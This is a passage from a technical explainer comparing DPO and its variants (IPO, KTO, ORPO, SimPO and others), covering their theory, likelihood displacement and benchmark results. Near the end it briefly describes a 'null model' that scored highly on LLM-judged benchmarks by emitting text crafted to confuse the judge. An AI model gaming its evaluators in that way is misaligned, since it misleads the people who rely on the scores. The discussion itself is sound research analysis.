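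The SimPO team claims a lead over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions. Their best-known result is a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. In September 2024 it was the top model under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers. Besides using the new loss, the team had the model write new answers and chose the training pairs with a stronger reward model than in their main experiments. They say that this change alone improves results significantly.

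SimPO is modestly more efficient than DPO. It ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that DPO would match it on memory if the reference log-probabilities were stored. In another footnote, they report that ORPO did better when started from an SFT model than from the base model, which undercuts the claim that ORPO makes a separate SFT stage unnecessary.

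### The worked pair under all five losses

The losses have different scales, so only the changes within a row mean anything. The last column is the case of likelihood displacement.

| Loss | Start (−40, −38) | After training (−39, −41) | Both answers lower (−45, −47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| IPO, target gap 5 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| KTO, $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$, mean of the two answers | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.456 |
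| ORPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 2.10 | 2.04 | 2.34 |
| SimPO, $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.90 |

Only ORPO has a higher loss in the last column than at the start, and the increase comes entirely from its SFT term. KTO scores the chosen answer by itself, and its loss on that answer rises from 0.475 to 0.623, but its loss on the rejected answer falls by almost as much. With a small $\beta$ the sigmoid is nearly a straight line over this range, so on balanced pairs the sum depends almost entirely on the gap. SimPO's loss rises slightly, but only because a drop of 6 is larger per token in the shorter answer.

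### Other variants, by what they change

Many later losses take one of these parts and adjust it. Conservative DPO, for instance, deals with wrong labels by assuming that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are reversed. It mixes the loss for the recorded order with a little of the loss for the opposite one:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

This loss is lowest at a finite gap, where $\sigma(\beta g) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that gap is about 22. Widening the gap further increases the loss, so conservative DPO gets the main benefit of IPO while staying within the Bradley–Terry model.

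Some variants change the data instead. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) compares answers to different prompts as well as answers to the same one. In the table, $\beta$ is the same parameter as in DPO, and the formulas for R-DPO and CPO follow Meng and colleagues.

| What changes | Variant | How |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Conservative DPO | Treats a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels as reversed |
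| Preference strength | ODPO (DPO with an offset) | Subtracts an offset inside the sigmoid, larger when the chosen answer is much better; needs scores or ratings as well as an order |
| Length | R-DPO | Adds $\alpha(\lvert y_w\rvert - \lvert y_l\rvert)$ inside the sigmoid, so a chosen answer that is merely longer teaches the model less |
| Translation, likelihood of good answers | CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) | Drops the reference model and adds SFT: $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$; its authors designed it for machine translation |
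| Calibration | Cal-DPO | Adds a term that ties the implicit reward of each answer to a fixed scale, instead of only the difference between them |
| Unpaired data | BCO (Binary Classifier Optimization) | Trains the log-ratio as a classifier of good and bad answers, on the same kind of data as KTO |
| Which answers to compare | *Relative Preference Optimization* | Adds comparisons across different prompts |
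| Individual tokens | Token-weighted losses | Give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the preference |
| Margin for each pair | *Margin Adaptive DPO* | Uses a reward model to adapt the margin |
| Margin for each pair | RMiPO, by Liao and colleagues | Computes the margin from the policy's own probabilities during training |

R-DPO adds a length term to the DPO loss. In the worked pair, the chosen answer is the shorter one, so this term is negative and the pair gets slightly more weight than in DPO. CPO compares total log-probabilities without correcting for length, and in Meng and colleagues' tests, models trained with CPO wrote answers about 50% longer than those trained with SimPO.

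The methods in the last two rows address the need for hyperparameter tuning, which the variants made worse. Liao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B at a range of settings and found that DPO's MT-Bench score varied sharply with $\beta$, although Rafailov and colleagues had presented DPO as working with virtually no tuning. At some values DPO did worse than the SFT model it started from, even though the training curves looked alike. SimPO's score depended mostly on $\gamma$. Every new method has its own settings, each run is expensive, and the best values change with the model and the data.

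*Margin Adaptive DPO* deals with this by bringing back the reward model that DPO removed. Liao and colleagues avoid an extra model. They compute how much more probable an answer is given its prompt than without it, a quantity called pointwise mutual information, and take the difference $d$ between the chosen and the rejected answer. This discounts bland replies that are likely after any prompt. The margin in the SimPO loss then becomes

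$$\gamma(x,y_w,y_l) = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,d)}$$

When the chosen answer fits its prompt no better than the rejected one, the pair gets the full margin $\gamma_{\max}$. The margin is 37% of the way from the minimum to the maximum at $d = 1$ and only 5% at $d = 3$, so training concentrates on pairs that the model does not yet separate well. Liao and colleagues claim better results than earlier methods with at least 15% less training overhead. Their formula still requires choosing $\beta$ and two margin bounds, whereas SimPO requires $\beta$ and one margin.

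## What theory says about the limits of DPO and its variants

DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF have different justifications, but mathematically they are the same method with different loss functions. A better loss can fix some of DPO's weaknesses. Others come from training on a fixed set of preference pairs, and a new loss does little about those unless the training data also includes new answers.

### One formula for DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF

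Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modelling as a classification task: given two answers, predict which one won. Statisticians have a long list of functions that turn the margin of such a prediction into a loss. DPO replaces the difference in reward with $\beta g$, where $g$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers. Tang and colleagues do the same with any convex function $f$ that slopes downwards at zero:

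$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[f(\beta g)\big]$$

| Method | $f(z)$, with $z = \beta g$ | Effect on a pair with a large gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | Widens the gap further, ever more weakly |
| SLiC-HF (ranking part) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | Leaves the pair alone once $z$ reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | Pulls the gap back towards $z = 1$ |

Whichever function one picks, the policy with the lowest possible loss is the optimal RLHF policy for a reward model trained with that same function. Choosing between DPO and IPO therefore means choosing how to fit a reward model. New variants are easy to produce by picking other functions. The statisticians' list included some that nobody had yet used for preference training, such as the exponential loss from the older AdaBoost algorithm, and Tang and colleagues derived three new variants from the list.

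The methods are most alike at the start of training, when $g$ is small. A Taylor expansion then gives

$$f(\beta g) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta g + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 g^2$$

In the expansion, the linear term widens the gap and the squared term holds the policy near its reference. IPO's loss has exactly this form. SLiC-HF is an exception because its function has a kink. The smooth functions differ here only in the ratio of the two derivatives, which is 1 for IPO and 1/2 for DPO, so DPO starts out like IPO with half the $\beta$. For the worked pair, with a gap of 4 and $\beta = 0.1$, the expansion and the true DPO loss both give 0.51. At a gap of 40, the true loss is 0.02 and the expansion gives 0.69. Apart from the difference in effective $\beta$, the choice of smooth function matters only for pairs whose gap has grown large in training.

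Tang and colleagues checked this on summarisation, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. They trained with each function at many values of $\beta$. For every function, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, and the peaks were about equally high and came at a similar distance. The squared loss did best with $\beta$ near 1 and most of the others near 10. When a language model judged the summaries instead, the functions again performed about equally, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of function. This is one task, but it suggests that if researchers tune a new loss carefully and leave DPO at a default $\beta$, the new loss can look better only because of the tuning.

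In January 2026 Raheja and Pochhi tried to unify many more methods, sorting them by the model of preference, by what holds the policy near its reference, and by whether the training answers are fixed or generated during training. The sorting is useful, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, and its objective is Tang and colleagues' formula. They also present KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, an online reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt) as special cases of this objective, but they do not fit it as written. KTO scores single answers, ORPO and SimPO have no reference model, and GRPO does not train on stored pairs. Raheja and Pochhi also leave out rewards that a program can check, and the effect of a model's limited capacity.

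### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The worked pair had the same DPO loss, 0.51, whether the chosen answer gained or lost probability. The loss can even be lower when the chosen answer loses probability. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers from −40 and −38 to −45 and −50. The log-ratios are then −5 and −12, the gap is 7, and the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. Because all the probabilities sum to 1, the probability these two answers lost has gone to answers that appear in no pair.

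Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and asked where the chosen answer's lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment ran DPO on one pair of tokens at a time, using a single prompt that asks the model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to harmless spellings such as lower-case "yes". Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large data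 sets or limited model capacity. This experiment had neither long answers nor a large data set, and a model of 8 billion parameters has ample capacity for one token.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a model represents words. The model stores a vector for every token, and a token becomes likelier when the model's internal state points in the direction of its vector. Training on a pair pushes the state along the chosen vector minus the rejected one. In a made-up one-dimensional example, "Yes" sits at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is +1, and moving the state in that direction favors "Yes" most. The more alike the two answers are, the more of their meaning cancels in the subtraction.

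For longer answers, the theory leads to a score that anyone can compute in one pass over the data. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

and a high value means that the model represents the two answers alike. Razin and colleagues took sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at different levels of the score and ran DPO on each set. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers lost. On low-scoring pairs they gained probability, as one would want. Counting how many characters or words differ between two answers did not predict displacement.

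The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even when it is trained to refuse more. Razin and colleagues started with two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They generated two answers from each model to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO solely to increase refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Test prompts showed similar drops. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never".

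They tested several remedies. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers, as CPO and some other variants do, stopped the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES score did better, raising refusals well above the starting point. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again. Pairs built from human-labelled answers by a varied set of models caused no displacement. A new loss can therefore limit the problem, but choosing pairs whose answers differ more works better. Sampling the answers from the model itself is not enough to prevent the problem, since the answers that caused the drop were sampled that way. A run that kept sampling during training would at some point draw answers that comply with harmful requests, and a judge could then mark them down. A single batch drawn at the start would miss those answers because training has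 not yet caused them.

It is less clear how much this matters outside safety. Many successful models were trained with DPO, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign. Raheja and Pochhi's survey lists IPO among the remedies, but Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement with IPO, as expected from a loss that depends only on $g$. The survey also wrongly attributes displacement to a larger gradient on the rejected answer's log-probability than on the chosen one's. In the DPO loss these two gradients are always equal in size, and the asymmetry appears only when differentiating with respect to the probabilities themselves.

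### A model that cannot express the true reward

DPO's closed form is the optimum over all possible policies, but a real model can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes how this affects DPO's claimed equivalence with RLHF.

Every setting of a model's parameters defines an implicit reward, and the rewards that a given model can define this way are a small part of all possible rewards. If the true reward behind the labels is among them, DPO finds it and reaches the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise, in what statisticians call misspecification, DPO finds the nearest reward the model can express, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result then depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

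Gopalan and colleagues show the damage with one prompt, three answers and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. Answers A, B and C have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's, and C's stays between them. The model therefore cannot rank the answers in their true order of B, A, C. A wins 73% of its comparisons with C, and if nearly all the comparisons are between these two, DPO raises $\theta$ until the implicit rewards match that figure. This makes B, the best answer, the least likely. The results for $\beta = 10$ are as follows.

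| | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 1.02 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–B | −0.05 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 1.02 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons A–C | +0.10 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.97 |

RLHF moves the probabilities in the right direction because it weights the three rewards by how often the policy gives each answer, regardless of how often labellers compared the answers. The DPO failure persists even with unlimited, noise-free labels and a perfect optimiser. It goes further than displacement because the best answer loses probability while a worse one gains it.

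The example proves that this can happen, but it has only one parameter, so it doesn't show how often a model with billions of parameters goes wrong in the same way. The comparison also assumes that RLHF has learned the true reward accurately. A reward model is also a finite network, so in practice RLHF has its own version of the problem. In *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a short talk on the result, Gopalan considers the dependence on the data the most disturbing part, because one generally cannot predict whether a given data set will lead to a good or a bad outcome.

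The proposed fix, AuxDPO, gives every answer in the data set its own trainable offset $\delta$ inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta g + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) + \text{penalty on } \delta$$

The offsets account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent. Without a restriction, they could fit all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing, so the penalty limits them to combinations that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged. In the example, this means A and B must get equal offsets. With an offset of 1.5 for both, the implicit rewards are −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, which the model can represent, and $\theta$ ends at −0.05, as under RLHF.

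Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly, DPO brought it to 27.1%, IPO to 31.7% and AuxDPO to 39.3%. AuxDPO's gain is very large for exam questions after training on general chat preferences, and it needs confirmation by another group. The guarantee behind AuxDPO also holds only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to its reference, whereas DPO users usually choose small values. With those reservations, a new loss or a different mix of comparisons can address misspecification, but more data in the same proportions cannot.

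### What fixed data and a fixed penalty leave out

Even a model that could express any reward learns only from the answers it sees. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods like DPO converge to the best policy if and only if the training data have global coverage. Roughly, this means that no policy the model could learn favours an answer that the data source almost never produces. Online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, meaning that the data cover the best policy's answers.

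Suppose a strange answer appears in no pair. The DPO loss is the same whether the policy gives it a probability of one in a million or one in ten, as long as the log-probability gaps between the paired answers don't change. In online training, the policy would start to generate the answer as it became more likely, and a low score from the reward model would push its probability back down. This relies on the reward model recognising a bad answer of a kind it may never have seen. Global coverage is out of reach for text, since any data set contains only a tiny share of the possible answers.

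Gopalan and colleagues' example narrows the positive half of the theorem by showing that global coverage can be enough only when the model can express the true reward. The example's reference model gives each of the three answers a third of the probability, the best possible coverage, and DPO can still fail.

The same blind spot affects the penalty for drift. In RLHF, the KL term averages over answers from the current policy. Tang and colleagues show that an offline loss instead holds the policy near its reference on the answers in the data set. The two penalties rise and fall together when the policy is close to the reference, but in their runs with a small $\beta$, the policy moved further away and the link became weak.

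The strength of the penalty is also harder to adjust in DPO than in RLHF. In RLHF, $\beta$ plays no part in training the reward model, so a developer can measure the drift on the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning and raise $\beta$ if the drift grows too fast, or reuse the reward model with another $\beta$. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss that fits the labels, so the developer chooses it before training, applies the same value to every prompt, and has to train again to try another. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the penalty also takes full effect only at the optimum and does not restrain the steps on the way there. Azar and colleagues objected that, with one label per pair, the optimum itself does not depend on the reference model. A real DPO model therefore stays near its starting point largely because of the low learning rate and the decision when to stop training.

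In the blog post *Continued musing on DPO*, the machine learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho adds that $\beta$ scales both the policy's log-probabilities and the reference model's. If two reference models rank all answers identically, but one favours the rejected answer of the worked pair by 2 and the other by 4, DPO steers towards different policies. Cho gives the reference model a separate weight, which SimPO, published as he was writing, in effect sets to zero. He also claims that DPO learns mostly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly, but his analysis holds for a simplified loss with a hinge. Under the actual DPO loss, every pair starts with a loss of 0.69 and the same weight in the gradient, whichever answer the reference model favours. Cho suspects that DPO owes its success more to luck, tuning and randomness than to its stated motivation.

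To address the drift, Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and computes the KL penalty on fresh answers from the current policy. These answers need no labels, so the method requires text generation but no judge. The paper reports better results than with DPO. HyPO changes the loss, but the change works only because the method adds new samples. Finding a good answer that is missing from the data also requires scoring what the policy produces.

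### The defence of offline methods

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism of DPO in *Explicit Preference Optimization* and conclude that offline training needs better losses. They also prove a limitation of DPO, IPO and every other loss that is a single-valleyed function of the gap. If the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others, any such loss that improves the poor prompts must make the ideal ones worse. This happens because the gap is zero for every pair when the policy equals its reference, whether the reference is good or bad on that prompt, and moving away from zero lowers the loss on practically any data.

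How much the theorem matters depends on what "ideal" means. Hu and colleagues mean a policy that reproduces the distribution of human preferences. If the labels imply 60%, 30% and 10% for three answers, the policy should give them in those proportions. RLHF with a weak penalty doesn't aim for this either, since it concentrates on the top answer. The theorem is therefore a concern for developers who want varied output, but not for those who want the best answer every time.

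Their method, EXPO, drops the implicit reward and comes in two forms. One adds two separate terms:

$$\log\Big(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big) \;-\; \lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}$$

The first term fits the labels without using a reference model. The second trains the policy to imitate the reference model's answers, including answers to prompts without labels. The other form is a regression that moves the policy's implied probability that the chosen answer wins towards a weighted average of 1 and the reference model's implied probability.

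In a toy problem where the true proportions of three answers were 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO recovered the proportions, while DPO and IPO with a very weak penalty ended up always giving the first answer. On Llama 3 8B, the regression form of EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length, against 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO both won 14.6%. The regression form depends only on the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the two answers, so its loss is the same at −39 and −41 as at −45 and −47, and it doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. The two-term form should help, because unusual answers can gain probability only if the reference model's usual answers lose it, and the second term resists that loss.

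Hu and colleagues argue for continued work on offline methods, even though several groups have found online training better. They say the evidence against offline training comes mostly from tests of DPO and its close relatives, so a loss without DPO's defects might do better. This remains a conjecture, since their experiments compare EXPO only with other offline methods. One common objection, that DPO makes no use of unlabeled prompts, does not apply to their two-term loss. But that loss does not fully resolve the coverage problem, because the extra answers come from the reference model and never from the policy as it changes.

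They also observe that many of the researchers who argue for online training still recommend DPO or IPO, applied to fresh pairs in repeated rounds. Flaws in the loss, and fixes for them, then carry over to the online version. This is a good reason to study loss functions, but a weaker argument for training on fixed data. Finally, they argue that offline training is much simpler and may come with convergence guarantees, which suits prototypes and groups with little computing power even if its results are somewhat worse.

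## Experiments that compare the variants with DPO

Papers that introduce a DPO variant nearly always report that it beats DPO. When researchers tune every method with similar care, the differences mostly shrink, and the ranking of the methods changes from study to study. In chat experiments by SimPO's developers, SimPO came first and most of the other variants scored below DPO. SimPO's lead over DPO was much smaller when another group tuned DPO more thoroughly. In mathematics, DPO beat KTO in a 2024 study and lost to it by a wide margin in a 2026 one.

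### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard score a model

Most of the chat results come from two automatic benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions from five older data sets. The tested model answers each question, and GPT-4 Turbo compares the answer with one that GPT-4 Turbo wrote earlier. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works the same way but uses 500 technical questions and baseline answers from the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

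As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It uses a regression to estimate how much the difference in length affects the judge's verdicts and what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard has no such correction. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on Mistral 7B Instruct, CPO, the variant that compares total log-probabilities, had a higher raw win rate than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (28.8% against 24.9%) but a lower length-controlled one (23.8% against 26.8%). On Arena-Hard, CPO had the highest win rate of all the methods at 22.6%, ahead of SimPO at 21.0% and DPO at 16.3%. Meng and colleagues suspect that CPO did so well there because its answers were longer.

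Correcting for length does not correct for other features that a judge may favor, such as headings, bullet points or a confident tone. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because training on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings moves a model towards GPT-4's preferences, and a close relative of GPT-4 then scores its answers. After SimPO training, Gemma 2 reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, far above Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, at 40.5%, and a later GPT-4 Turbo, at 55.0%. On Chatbot Arena, the same training moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th. People did prefer the new version, but its AlpacaEval 2 score greatly overstates how it compares with the largest models.

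The best-known attack on such benchmarks is the "null model", a program that returns the same meaningless text whatever the question. It scored highly on them when the text was crafted to confuse the judge. Nobody has shown that DPO variants exploit the judge in this way, and a model trained on ordinary preference pairs is unlikely to learn to produce such text. But the result shows that a high win rate doesn't prove the answers are good.

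The older MT-Bench, with only 80 questions, hardly separates the methods. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, every method in Meng and colleagues' comparison scored between 7.9 and 8.3 with GPT-4 as judge, and the starting model scored 8.1.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

For their comparison, Meng and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two setups each. In the "base" setup, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on UltraChat, a public set of about 200,000 conversations, and then trained on the UltraFeedback pairs. In the "instruct" setup, they started from the chat model that the developer had released and made new pairs for it. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model, PairRM, picked the best and the worst. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

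| Method | Mistral, base setup | Llama 3, base setup | Mistral, instruct setup | Llama 3, instruct setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 18.2 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 17.6 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 35.6 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 14.2 | 24.5 | 33.1 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 28.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 | 12.3 | 24.1 | 26.9 |
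| RRHF | 11.6 | 12.1 | 25.3 | 31.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

Six of the methods score below DPO in every column. R-DPO, which only adds a length term to the DPO loss, is slightly ahead in three columns and slightly behind in one. Meng and colleagues conclude that many variants have no advantage over standard DPO in practice. But SimPO scores at least 3.8 points above DPO in every column. On Arena-Hard, its lead shrinks to 1.2 points for Llama 3 in the instruct setup.

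Some of SimPO's lead may come from tuning, because the developers of a method know best where its good settings are. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier papers had probably underestimated the importance of tuning, and they tried four learning rates for every method. They combined these with three values of $\beta$ for DPO, which makes 12 combinations, and with two values of $\beta$ and six margins for SimPO, which makes 48. More attempts give more chances of a lucky score, but luck alone doesn't explain much of the lead. If all settings were equally good and the scores differed only by the benchmark's sampling error of about 0.8 points, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about half a point. SLiC-HF did badly even with 64 combinations.

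A more important question is whether the search covers the settings where a method works. The highest learning rate in this search was $10^{-6}$, a fifth of the starting value that KTO's developers recommend. Meng and colleagues had advice from one of KTO's developers on reproducing the method, but they trained it with a different optimizer from the original. The DPO search may also have been too narrow. On Mistral, they found that a smaller $\beta$ could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score, and the smallest value they tried for DPO was 0.01.

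*RainbowPO*, a 2024 framework, separated the variants' changes to DPO, such as length normalisation and a margin, and combined the useful ones in one loss rather than ranking whole variants. This is a sensible way to find out which changes work well together, although the framework's success also depends on an automatic judge.

### The same comparison with more tuning

The most careful test of whether these differences are real comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They took eight methods and put all of them through the same two stages, SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. For each method, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. Their largest chat experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, nearly the same starting point as Meng and colleagues' base setup with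 Llama 3 8B, so one can put the Arena-Hard win rates side by side:

| Method | Meng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 21.5 |

SimPO's lead over DPO falls from 7.5 points to 2.5, and each score in the right-hand column has a margin of error of about two points either way. ORPO gains the most and ends up within a point of SimPO. The base models differ slightly and the two groups' code may differ too, so tuning alone doesn't explain the change. But at least one of the two rankings of ORPO must reflect something other than the loss. The results for IPO on Mistral 7B conflict in a similar way. IPO had the best length-controlled win rate of all eight methods in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, 24.5%, but Meng and colleagues had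 measured 11.8% on the same base model and data, which was below DPO.

ORPO improved because Gorbatovski and colleagues changed how it trains. They noticed that the preference term in its loss already contains something very like the SFT term. The easiest way to see this is through ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), a method similar to ORPO that scores the two answers separately. Writing $P_w$ and $P_l$ for the typical token probabilities of the chosen and the rejected answer, the preference part of ASFT is

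$$-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{P_w}{1-P_w}\Big) - \log\sigma\Big(-\log\frac{P_l}{1-P_l}\Big) = -\log P_w - \log(1-P_l)$$

because the sigmoid undoes the log-odds. The term $-\log P_w$ is exactly the SFT loss on the chosen answer. ORPO's preference part differs from this only by one more term:

$$-\log P_w - \log(1-P_l) + \log\big(P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)\big)$$

For the worked pair, with $P_w = 0.142$ and $P_l = 0.194$, the ASFT part is 2.17 and the added term is −1.27. They sum to the 0.90 calculated earlier for ORPO.

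If the preference term already raises the probability of the chosen answer, a model that has been through SFT does not need a separate SFT term in the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback for both stages. The original ORPO, which starts from the base model, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then training with only ORPO's preference term gave 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Running SFT first but keeping the SFT term in the loss gave 13.4%, so the extra term hurt performance. These results support Meng and colleagues' finding that ORPO benefits from a separate SFT stage.

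They also gave ORPO and ASFT a $\beta$ inside the sigmoid, which neither had as published. That helped both methods.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues found one difference that remained after tuning, the advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones. Pairwise losses, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term, depend on the difference between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected one's separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one. Scoring answers against a reference model rather than by their odds made no consistent difference.

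To check that this result was not due to a chance grouping, they considered all 70 ways of splitting the eight methods into two groups of four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the split into pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest gap on every metric, which corresponds to a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014. This test treats the eight scores as fixed and does not measure how much they would change if the models were trained again. Their classification of Cal-DPO as pointwise is also debatable, because its loss contains the whole DPO term.

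Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this by noting that a pairwise loss stays the same when the scores of all answers to one prompt rise or fall together, as when both answers in the worked pair became less likely. A pointwise loss does change, so they argue that training uses part of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level for each prompt instead of correcting pairs that are still in the wrong order. Ignoring these shared shifts permits likelihood displacement, but they also see it as a reason DPO learns efficiently.

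The account predicts a gap between methods only on tasks of middling difficulty, because the model has more than enough capacity for both jobs on an easy task and can do neither on a very hard one. The results fit this prediction. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama summarised Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons, and the small differences followed no pattern (the best was a pointwise method, APO-Zero, at 92.6%, against 91.2% for DPO). The same model also showed no clear separation between methods on UltraFeedback. But one recognises "middling difficulty" only after seeing the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues support the mechanism with toy experiments and measurements on real data, and leave to later work the question of whether it predicts anything new.

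They did not test KTO, which scores single answers and would therefore count as pointwise. Their reasoning implies that it should perform no better than DPO.

### Mathematics: KTO behind DPO, then ahead

Mathematics has the advantage that no judge is necessary, because an answer is right or wrong. Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024), in *PORT*, trained Falcon2, an open model with 11 billion parameters, on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. They split each worked solution into steps, about 34,000 in all. Each correct step served as a chosen answer, and the rejected answer was the same step with its digits replaced at random. "Natalia sold 48/2 = 24 clips in May" became "Natalia sold 32/4 = 19 clips in May". The scores are percentages of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems:

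| Base model | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.66 | 55.43 | 58.91 | 56.40 | 54.59 | 55.42 |

DPO solved 33 more problems than IPO and 57 more than KTO, which solved one fewer than the untrained base model. Lahlou and colleagues conclude that the variants bring no improvement "even with extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately". But they report tuning only $\beta$ for IPO and KTO, while for DPO they also tuned the learning rate, the optimizer and the number of passes through the data. They reused DPO's learning rate for IPO and KTO, although it is usually too low for KTO.

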